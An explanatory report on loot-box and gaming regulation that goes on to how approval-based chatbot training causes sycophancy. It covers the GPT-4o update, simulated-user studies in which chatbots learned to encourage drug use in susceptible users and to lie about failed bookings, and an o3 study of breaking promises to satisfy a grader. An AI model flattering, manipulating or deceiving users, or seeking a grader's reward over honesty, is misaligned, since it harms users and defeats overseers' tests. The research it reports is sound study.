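In 2018 Belgium's gambling regulator, the Gaming Commission, concluded that paid loot boxes were gambling under existing law, so companies that sold them without a gambling licence risked criminal prosecution. Belgium defines gambling broadly. The commission told Xiao that even games that simulate gambling and never pay out money count as gambling, according to *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”*, a summary from the peer review of his study.

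Some large companies complied with Belgium's loot box ban. Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix stopped selling loot boxes there, according to MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*, and Activision Blizzard never released its phone game Diablo Immortal in the country.

Most other companies kept selling random rewards in Belgium. In *Breaking Ban* (2023), Xiao found that 82% of the country's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games still made money from them in mid-2022. The share was 80% among games rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. A year earlier, Xiao and other researchers had found loot boxes in 77% of the top games in Britain, which had no ban. The dates and games differ, but the comparison shows no sign that the ban made loot boxes less common in Belgium's top games.

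The law may still have had some effect. When a company withdraws a game, another takes its place in the top-100 chart. Xiao warns that this lets companies that ignore the law replace those that follow it. The chart also doesn't show whether Belgians spent less on loot boxes than they otherwise would have. Players of the withdrawn games were probably better protected, although Xiao could easily get around the companies' technical blocks. He expects some very dedicated players to do the same, and they are likely to include the biggest and most vulnerable spenders.

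The regulator lacked the money and staff to pursue hundreds of companies, many of them abroad. In December 2024 it admitted that the ban had "proved difficult to enforce" and concluded that a ban was not desirable, according to *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*, a web page that tracks the influence of this research. A month later, in a case against Apple, an Antwerp court ruled that paid loot boxes are illegal in Belgium. It also referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, but the two sides settled before the EU court ruled.

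In 2020 a Dutch court approved the gambling regulator's €10 million penalty against EA over the card packs in its FIFA football games. The highest Dutch administrative court overturned the penalty in 2022. Because players mostly open packs to build a team and play football with it, the court treated the packs as part of that game of skill, not as a separate game of chance.

Brazil has banned loot boxes only for minors. A child-protection law passed in September 2025 took effect in March 2026. It prohibits loot boxes in games that are aimed at under-18s or likely to be played by them, according to the game's age rating. The maximum fine is 10% of a company's Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation. The ban has been in force for less than a year, so there has been little time to measure its effects. A company could respond by seeking an adult rating and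 keeping its loot boxes, and the ban's effect would then depend largely on how well the company checks players' ages.

### Publishing the odds

The mildest rule requires companies to publish the odds for their loot boxes but lets them keep selling the same ones. China has had this rule since 2017. In *Gaming the system* (2021), Xiao and three colleagues found loot boxes in 91 of the 100 highest-grossing Chinese iPhone games. About 96% of these published odds somewhere, but only about 5% displayed them automatically on the purchase screen. In the others, players had to look for them, for example behind a small button or on the game's website.

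Xiao and colleagues later surveyed Chinese players for *Opening Pandora's Loot Box* (2022). About 85% of the loot box buyers had seen published odds, and 19% of those said they had spent less as a result. If both figures are right, disclosure reduced spending for roughly one buyer in six. People are unreliable judges of why they spent less, but the result suggests that disclosure helps a minority of buyers and doesn't change how much most of them spend.

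This is not very surprising, because a player who reads that an item has a 1% chance may not realise how much it is likely to cost her. Companies could instead show her how much she would need to spend for a 50% chance of getting it, which was about $172 in the earlier example with $2.49 keys.

Published odds also have to be true. In January 2024 South Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined the games company Nexon 11.6 billion won (about $9 million) over MapleStory, the game whose Japanese version had pioneered random prizes 20 years before. Players paid for "cubes" that randomly changed the bonuses on their equipment. The commission found that Nexon had quietly lowered the odds of popular bonuses, and that for nearly ten years some of the most wanted combinations were impossible to get. No player could have proved this from her own results, because they would have looked much the same as bad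 luck.

In March 2024 South Korea made disclosure, previously voluntary, a legal duty, and a government body actively monitors compliance. *Better than industry self-regulation*, a study by Xiao and a colleague, found better compliance there than under voluntary rules.

British gambling law covers games of chance for money or prizes worth money, so it doesn't cover most loot boxes. In 2022 the government decided not to widen the law and asked the industry to act instead. Ukie, the trade body for British game companies, published a set of principles in July 2023 and gave companies a year to adopt them. It promised that games that broke the rules would face heavy fines and removal from app stores.

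Researchers checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games before and after the July 2024 deadline. None of those with loot boxes asked for explicit parental consent before letting under-18s buy them, according to a research summary from the Royal Society (2025). Only 23.5% mentioned loot boxes in their marketing, and 8.6% consistently disclosed the odds. The researchers reported the offending games to Ukie and the government. More than six months later, all of those games were still on sale and breaking the rules.

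An earlier study found that 64% of top British games with loot boxes disclosed some odds in 2021, when Apple's own rules already required it, compared with 8.6% in the later study. The later study counted only consistent disclosure, so the two figures don't show that companies got worse. The measured compliance rate depends heavily on whether a researcher accepts any disclosure or only one that a player could rely on.

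### Limits on playing time

China has also limited how long children may play. From November 2019, companies could let under-18s play for at most 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and not at all at night. In 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays only. Players register with their real names so that companies can identify minors.

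David Zendle and colleagues tested the 2019 rule in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023), using records of about seven billion hours of play from more than two billion Chinese accounts. They counted an account as heavily used in a week if someone played on it for more than four hours a day on at least six days. An account was 1.14 times as likely to be heavily used in any given week after the rule as before it, although the government had hoped the limits would reduce heavy play.

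The records didn't include players' ages, so the study is weaker evidence about children than it first appears. If minors were a tenth of the heavy players and the rule stopped all of them, a rise of about 27% among adults would still have produced an overall rise of 14%. An increase that large seems unlikely over a short period, but a smaller effect on children would be easier to miss. The study also doesn't cover the stricter limits of 2021. A Chinese industry body reported in 2022 that more than 75% of minors were playing for under three hours a week and declared that youth gaming addiction was "basically solved", but it had a strong incentive to report success to the government.

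From 2011, South Korea barred under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. The ban never covered most phone games, and children could log in with a parent's identity. By the time the government abolished the ban at the start of 2022, much of the play it was meant to prevent had moved to phones.

### Age ratings

PEGI, which sets age ratings for games in most of Europe, used to rate them mainly on content such as violence. Since June 2026, it has rated any game that sells random items at 16 or higher. This raised the rating of the football game EA Sports FC, which sells card packs, from PEGI 3 (Petrov, 2026, *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*). Australia introduced a milder rule in 2024, with a minimum rating of M, which means a game isn't recommended for under-15s.

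A higher rating gives parents a clearer warning and companies that want to sell to families a reason to drop loot boxes. It doesn't stop a 12-year-old who already has the game from playing it. Ratings also depend on the rating body knowing what each game contains, which has been a problem on phones. Xiao checked popular Google Play games known to have loot boxes and reported in *Beneath the Label* (2023) that about 71% lacked the warning label that industry rules required. The 2026 change is too recent to know whether companies redesigned games to avoid the higher rating.

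### Consumer law and the courts

The United States has no national law on loot boxes, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2022 Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, agreed to pay $520 million to settle two FTC cases. Of this, $245 million was to refund players for purchases they hadn't meant to make. The FTC alleged that confusing buttons led players to buy items with a single press, even while waking the game from sleep mode. It also alleged that children could spend money on a parent's stored card without permission, and that Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges. The other $275 million was a penalty for violating children's privacy.

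The settlement required Epic to get clear consent before charging anyone and to switch off voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers. The FTC had sent out almost $200 million in refunds by mid-2025, and few other interventions in the industry have returned money to players.

In January 2025 the publisher of Genshin Impact settled an FTC case about loot boxes. The FTC alleged that the company had misled players about their chances of winning rare characters and hidden the boxes' real cost behind several layers of virtual currency. The company agreed to pay $20 million, to disclose odds and exchange rates, and to offer loot boxes for real money as well as virtual currency. It also agreed not to sell them to under-16s without a parent's consent. The payment was small for a game that had earned billions of dollars. Because the company settled, the terms bind only that company,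 and no court decided whether its loot boxes were unlawful.

In February 2026, New York's attorney general sued Valve, alleging that the loot boxes in Counter-Strike 2 and two other games are illegal gambling. The state's definition of gambling, like many others, requires a prize of value. Players can sell what they win on Valve's marketplace, so it is harder for Valve than for most companies to argue that the prizes are worthless. Valve has contested the suit.

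A Brazilian court has already accepted an argument of this kind where children are concerned. In June 2026 it ruled against Blizzard and several other companies in civil cases that the children's rights organisation ANCED had brought in 2021, before Brazil's ban. ANCED argued that loot boxes were disguised gambling aimed at children, citing the random prizes, coloured lights and limited-time events. The court agreed that loot boxes like those in Overwatch and Hearthstone are gambling for minors, according to GameZone's *Lootboxen sind Glücksspiel, und deshalb muss Blizzard zahlen* (2026).

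The court ordered Microsoft, which owns Blizzard, to pay about $12.6 million in total, including $3.5 million over Blizzard's games. The money goes to a public legal aid fund for young people. The companies must also compensate minors who can prove a claim, refund parents whose children bought loot boxes without permission, verify ages, and show the odds on the purchase screen. They could still appeal when the ruling came out.

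Players have also sued over addiction, which doesn't require them to show that anything in the game was gambling. A Florida teenager is suing over Roblox and Fortnite in a federal court in California. He claims that the companies market the games as educational and safe, even for classrooms, but that his addiction to gaming harmed his schoolwork, according to Law360's *Roblox, Fortnite Not Actually Classroom-Safe, Student Says*.

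Plaintiffs like him have to show that the game's design caused the harm. That will be hard, because many people with gaming problems also have depression or attention deficit disorder, which may have caused the gaming problems. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents. If those include A/B tests of streaks or timers, we could learn more from them about the effects of these features than from anything companies have published so far.

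### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the broadest set of rules so far, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would replace the EU's 2005 law on unfair commercial practices and add rules on dark patterns, addictive design and in-game spending. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, and they may change it a great deal.

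The rules for games would depend on the player's age.

| Feature | Under-18s | Adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid random rewards, including loot boxes, prize wheels and card packs | Banned | Allowed, with published odds and a way to switch them off |
| Paying to win or to progress | Banned | Allowed |
| Virtual currency that players buy | Off unless a parent approves; prices also in real money | Allowed, with prices also in real money |

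Petrov explains that the real-money price would ignore bulk discounts. If a game sells 1,000 coins for €10 and 6,000 coins for €50, a costume that costs 1,000 coins would have to show a price of €10, even though a player who bought the larger bundle paid only €8.33 for them.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would also let users of any online service switch off features that encourage compulsive use, whether that effect is designed or only reasonably foreseeable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Examples include autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks, notifications the user didn't trigger and certain interactions with AI. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that this act and the KIDS Act, a separate September proposal about children, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their provisions.

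Consumer law protects people when they make commercial decisions, such as whether to buy something. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note that another clause in the proposal would count continuing to use a service as one of those decisions. A company that manipulated a player into staying for another hour could then break the law even if she spent no money.

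Enforcement would be much stronger than in Belgium. The Commission could investigate the largest cross-border cases itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that central enforcement is the real reason for replacing the old directive, which each country wrote into its own law, with a regulation that applies directly. Companies would have 12 months to comply after the act entered into force, which the blog post describes as short. The act would also ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new rules.

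Two European trade bodies called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" in a statement quoted in Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026). They said it would leave players with fewer games and undermine "the protections that already work", meaning age ratings, parental controls and spending tools. Apple, Google, TikTok and others had already told the Commission that existing EU law covers these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The British results make it hard to believe that the industry's own rules work. Parental controls may be better, but parents have to find them and set them up.

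The industry has a stronger point about which games the rules for minors would cover. A company would have to follow them if it knew "with reasonable certainty" that a player was under 18, or if its game was aimed at minors. In a draft that leaked the day before publication, minors counted as a significant part of a game's audience if they made up at least 25% of it, and age ratings could be used as evidence of a game's intended audience (Mobilegamer.biz, *EU's draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes, virtual currencies*, 2026). The trade bodies conclude that the rules would in practice treat every game rated below PEGI 18 as a children's game.

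If so, Petrov points out, the act would clash with PEGI's new rule. Loot boxes give a game a PEGI 16 rating, which would put it in the group where they are banned. A publisher could sell them only in a game rated 18, and even then not to anyone it knew was younger. Germany's games association also objects that a 17-year-old would face the same bans as a 6-year-old. The text also doesn't specify how a game that adults and teenagers play together should handle purchases needed to progress.

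Critics on the other side think the act is too weak. The consumer organisation BEUC has welcomed it, but its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) had called in March for a complete ban on paid loot boxes, pay-to-win purchases and premium currencies, with no exception for adults. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects mainly to the off switch. She works for European Digital Rights, an association of digital-rights groups, and argues that users shouldn't have to protect themselves from features that companies design and test to hold their attention. She expects companies to make the settings as tiresome as cookie banners. She also worries that a company could defend an otherwise unlawful feature by pointing to the switch.

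The Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In its public consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to let users opt in, though people who answer such consultations are not typical of the public.

Whether loot boxes are on or off by default probably matters a lot. In one study, optional limits cut phone use by about 16%, so a switch can help people who want one. But the participants had signed up for the study, and the tool's makers wanted them to use it. A game company would prefer that its players not find the switch. People who have lost control of their spending may also be the least likely to turn off loot boxes, and the act as proposed does not cap what adults can spend.

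### Which rules worked

Rules changed what companies did when someone could easily check for compliance and credibly punish those who ignored them. Publishing odds became common in Chinese games because anyone can see whether a game does it and the state can take the game off the market. The FTC got Epic to make detailed changes because it had a strong case against a single company with a lot to lose. Belgium's threat worked on large companies with reputations to protect, but smaller ones abroad could reasonably bet that nobody would pursue them. If a company earns €5 million a year from loot boxes in a country and has a 2% chance of a €10 million fine, its expected penalty is €200,000, so it will make far more by ignoring the law. Ukie's threats were weaker still, because a trade body would have had to punish the companies it represents.

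We know much less about whether these rules helped players. Most studies counted how many games complied. The survey of Chinese players and the study of playing time looked at players' behaviour, and neither found much change. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of the rules left players better off than they would have been otherwise.

Narrow legal definitions have let companies keep selling things very similar to what was banned. In 2012, Japan's consumer agency declared "complete gacha" illegal. This mechanic required players to collect a full set of random prizes to win a rarer one. Companies dropped it within weeks but kept selling ordinary random draws, which still earn large sums. The Dutch card packs remained legal because they were part of a larger game.

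Companies that tune games by experiment are especially good at replacing banned features. After a ban, the company still wants more revenue and playing time, and its next A/B tests will show which of the remaining features raises them most. A company that can't sell loot boxes to teenagers might try selling limited-time costumes at fixed prices, and one that has to limit streaks might send more notifications.

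The proposed EU rule on addictive features would be harder to evade in this way because it covers any feature that foreseeably encourages compulsive use, whatever its form. It would also be harder to apply. An inspector can see whether a game has a loot box, but to show that a feature encourages compulsive play, she would need to know how it affects players. The best source for that is the company's own experiments, but companies usually record only how long people played and how much they spent.

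## What does training on user approval teach a model to do?

Unlike most game companies, chatbot makers train their products partly on what people say they like. People like accurate, useful answers, but they also like being told they are right. Training on approval can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

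### From ratings to a trained chatbot

The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People choose between two answers to the same question, and the company fits a reward model to their choices. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

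Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that best predict people's choices.

Finally, the company trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If it did nothing else, the chatbot could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The company therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's starting point, and the chatbot maximises

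average score − penalty × distance from the starting point.

The distance (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the exact solution to this problem, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(score / penalty).

Suppose the chatbot can give the man with the weak business plan either a flattering answer or an accurate one, and before training it gives them equally often. People prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time, so its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5. With a penalty of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(ln 1.5/0.1) = 1.5^10, or about 58, so the chatbot now flatters him about 98% of the time.

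| Penalty | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Flattery after training, if 50% before | Flattery after training, if 1% before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 37% |

In this example, 60% of people preferred the flattering answer, and training produced a chatbot that flatters nearly every time, although nobody had wanted one that did so. It flatters even the 40% who preferred the accurate answer. If 60% had preferred the accurate answer instead, the same training would have produced a chatbot that flatters less than 2% of the time.

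Real chatbots can give many different answers, and one very good answer can change the result. Suppose the flattering answer beats each of nine accurate answers 60% of the time, but loses 99% of the time to a tenth, which tactfully explains how to fix the plan. Its average lead over the ten, in log-odds, is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09. Even weak training would then reduce flattery, although people chose the flattering answer in 54% of the comparisons.

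A company can also use a reward model without retraining the chatbot, by sending the highest-scoring of several drafts, as Chai's companion app did. If each draft is equally likely to be flattering or accurate, and flattering drafts always score slightly higher, the user gets an accurate answer only when every draft is accurate, which happens less than 2% of the time with six drafts.

### What people reward

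The 60% preference for flattery in this example is invented. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a preference in 15,000 real comparisons that Anthropic had used for training. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and then predicted people's choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but even a small preference can have a large effect on what a model learns. With a 56% preference for flattery and a penalty of 0.1, the chatbot in the example would still flatter 92% of the time.

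People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal. To test cases where these preferences conflicted, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write persuasive answers agreeing with them. The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, scored these answers higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who weren't allowed to look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

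Optimising responses with this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. As Claude 2's reinforcement learning went on, it gave more biased feedback on arguments that users said they liked and repeated users' mistakes more often. But using the same reward model to choose the best of several drafts from another model reduced some kinds of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

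Shapira and colleagues have since found the same mixture in public reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and used the reward models to score the replies. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of a chatbot's drafts made it more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, as the formula predicts.

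They also conjecture that models will become more sycophantic when trained on ratings from the people who asked the questions than on ratings from independent raters. The man with the business plan believes in it, so he has more reason to enjoy the praise than a stranger rating the same two answers. Nobody has tested the conjecture directly, but if it is right, training on thumbs-up buttons is riskier than training on ratings from paid raters.

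### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI added thumbs-up data to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, for an update released over 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost any idea they had, and VentureBeat (2025) described reports of it supporting delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI later said that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

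The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes each change looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases.

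The formula shows how changes that seem harmless separately can do this. Suppose the main signal puts the accurate answer ahead by 0.3, and each of three changes adds 0.12 to the score of the flattering one. With a penalty of 0.1 and a chatbot that began by giving both answers equally often, flattery is at 5% without the changes. One change raises it to 14%, two to 35% and all three to 65%. A company that tested each change separately might accept all of them. (These numbers are illustrative, as OpenAI has not published the real ones.)

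OpenAI tested the finished model before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and released the update, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

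The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it largely measured what OpenAI had just trained the model to increase. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well in a test that counts them. A game company has the same difficulty when it judges a loot box designed to raise revenue by how much revenue it brings in.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. On Tuesday OpenAI said in a statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and later promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour.

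This is the best-documented case of training on approval data going wrong in a widely used product, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published a comparison with a version trained without that signal. The problem was so obvious that users noticed within days, and a model that flattered people slightly more subtly might have stayed in use for much longer.

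### How much sycophancy comes from approval?

Researchers can study the causes more directly in open models, whose developers publish a copy of the model saved after each stage of training. Before preference training, a model normally learns to predict ordinary text (pretraining) and then to imitate example answers (fine-tuning).

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured three kinds of sycophancy in three small open models at each stage of training. After fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The training examples with the strongest internal signs of sycophancy also came from fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of example answers may be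 more to blame for sycophancy than people's preferences.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about one of the same models, OLMo 3, finding that sycophancy emerges during preference training. When the researchers instead trained the model only to imitate the preferred answers, sycophancy rose less than half as much, so much of the effect seems to come from contrasting preferred answers with rejected ones.

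Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. When the question came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even models with only pretraining moved towards B, and they moved further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. That is a reasonable habit to learn from human writing, since professors are more often right. But models with only pretraining mostly kept their answer when a user objected without giving a reason, while every model with later training gave in more often. When the user named an alternative, most of the later models gave up answers they had strongly favoured about as often as ones they had barely favoured, which looks more like compliance than weighing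 evidence.

These studies rule out the simple story that pretraining produces an honest model and approval then corrupts it, but they are weaker evidence that approval doesn't matter. Yang and colleagues point out that larger commercial models, themselves trained on preferences, wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. A small model that imitates a flattering one can learn to flatter without anyone rating its answers. The results may also not hold for larger models, or when a company adds its own users' ratings to training, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

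### Treating susceptible users differently

Everyone who used GPT-4o got the same sycophantic model. A chatbot could also learn to behave badly only with people who reward it for doing so, which would be much harder to notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used simulated users because training a chatbot this way on real people would be expensive and ethically doubtful.

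The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chatbot from Meta. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers. After each round, they trained the chatbot towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated version.

Some users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft. These users liked being encouraged, and within a few rounds of training the chatbot was encouraging drug use. By then it was also claiming that bookings had succeeded when the booking tool had failed and users couldn't see that it had. It left out the risks when users asked whether to try something dangerous for the first time, and it agreed with extreme views when users wanted to talk about politics.

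Williams and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot on simulated users, 98% of whom rewarded good advice and 2% of whom rewarded encouragement to take drugs. They used this split because it isn't realistic that every user would reward such encouragement. The chatbot learned to give the 98% good advice and to encourage the 2% to take drugs. It told the two groups apart by their descriptions, which implied, for instance, that someone was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It still did this when the descriptions contained other clues instead.

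A chatbot can maximise approval by treating susceptible users differently from everyone else. Out of 100 users, giving everyone good advice pleases 98 and encouraging everyone pleases the other two, so a chatbot that can tell them apart pleases all 100. Game companies single out high spenders in a similar way, but somebody has to decide to look for them, whereas this chatbot learned to identify susceptible users during training without being told to. The trained chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

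The researchers tried two main fixes. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, where they made up as much as three-quarters of the total. The therapy chatbot remained about as harmful but did better on the standard tests, so a developer might have believed the fix had worked.

The researchers then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove any conversation it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from it. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Such messages could easily pass for friendly advice, and the filter often missed them. When the researchers let a chatbot reason privately before answering, it almost always justified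 harmful answers as good for the user.

The simulation has serious limits. The researchers wrote the users' tastes, so the results show what training does if such people exist but don't measure how common they are. Williams and colleagues admit that the scenario about trying something risky is unrealistic, because the simulated users always had a good experience if they went ahead. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so users couldn't return later to complain about, for example, a flight that didn't exist. The models are small and now old, although the harm also appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters. A real company would also combine user ratings with many other signals.

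Still, the 2% result requires only that a few people reward answers that are bad for them, and some of the Claude users who rated their conversations seem to have done so.

### When an answer changes the person who rates it

The simulated users had fixed tastes, and so did the people in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which each person has an impulsive and a thoughtful self. Real people's tastes and beliefs change, partly because of what they read and whom they talk to. A system that maximises approval can therefore raise it by changing the user instead of improving its answers.

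*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first time a system shows him one, he rates it −100, but it also turns him into a believer. From then on, he rates each one +100. If showing him nothing scores 0, leaving him alone for ten rounds earns 0, while showing him a conspiracy theory every round earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. A system that maximises his ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him. Bob will be satisfied with the result, although it would have appalled him beforehand.

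Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, because showing him the first conspiracy theory lowers the reward by 100 and the gains come later. But a system that planned this way would have no reason to avoid clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately and only later makes people trust the site less. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people badly. They then compare eight ways to decide whose judgement the system should satisfy.

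| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
| --- | --- |
| The user's at each moment | It can pay to make him easier to please |
| The user's at the end | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user's at the start | He may be stuck with views he would have outgrown |
| The user's as it would have developed without the system | The system has no reason to help him improve on that, and can still influence him badly |
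| The user's at each moment, with any influence on him forbidden | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The user's at the next moment only | Delayed costs, as with clickbait, don't count |
| One version of the user, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version the user could become, all of whom must prefer the system to none | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

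Carroll and colleagues think standard chatbot training comes close to letting the user judge at the end, because people rate an answer after reading it. The man with the business plan rates the answer after its praise has made him more confident. An answer that persuades him of something false can earn the same thumbs-up as one that informs him.

Some influence is good, and people go to teachers and therapists for it. Someone who hates classical music at first and comes to love it could have the same ratings as Bob, so deciding which changes to allow takes a judgement about what is good for people. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without having settled the theory.

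### Learning what the grader wants

A model can get high scores by doing what its developers intended, or by working out what the grader (whatever scores its answers) will reward. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two approaches look identical, so training can't easily favour one over the other.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One set of documents says that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task, while its leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these goals.

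In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then gets a coding task that it can complete only by using that tool. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

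The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers found a similar trend in trivial coding style choices. Averaged over 14 kinds of task, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership as training went on. When the documents instead set users' preferences against the leadership's, its choices changed much less.

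The graders in this training run scored tasks such as coding, not user satisfaction, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. It is still unknown whether models trained on users' thumbs-up ratings learn to seek approval in the same way. If they do, tests for sycophancy will become less reliable, because a model that recognises such a test could answer bluntly when it expects bluntness to score well, yet still flatter users who reward it for doing so.

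### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Sycophancy has persisted since the GPT-4o episode. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model tested gave users more reasons for their view than against it, and on average agreed with and flattered them. Sycophancy shows no significant trend across models released since 2024. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models abandoned a correct answer in 13% to 27.5% of cases when users insisted on a false one. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. Some of these models are now fairly old, including o3, which abandoned correct answers in 18% of cases.

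Developers can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, a model from mid-2026, is markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

Such results are hard to compare because small details of a test can affect them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that models score quite differently when the user asks a question instead of asserting something, and that many tests rely on an AI judge that nobody has checked against human opinion. Yao and colleagues add that a model may keep its answer more often because it was already more confident, even if the user's opinion influences it just as much. A model that changes its answers less often therefore hasn't necessarily become less deferential.

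### What approval is good for

Companies should still pay attention to what users like. Most people who ask for help with a spreadsheet want the formula to work, and they will mark down an answer that doesn't. OpenAI still describes thumbs ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In the research on sycophancy, the raters in the 2023 data rewarded truthfulness as well as agreement, and the reward models favoured correcting the user on most of the questions that Shapira and colleagues tested.

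Approval also contains information that developers can't easily get elsewhere. They can check a proof or run a program without asking anyone, but they have to ask people whether an explanation was clear or a reply to a grieving person was kind.

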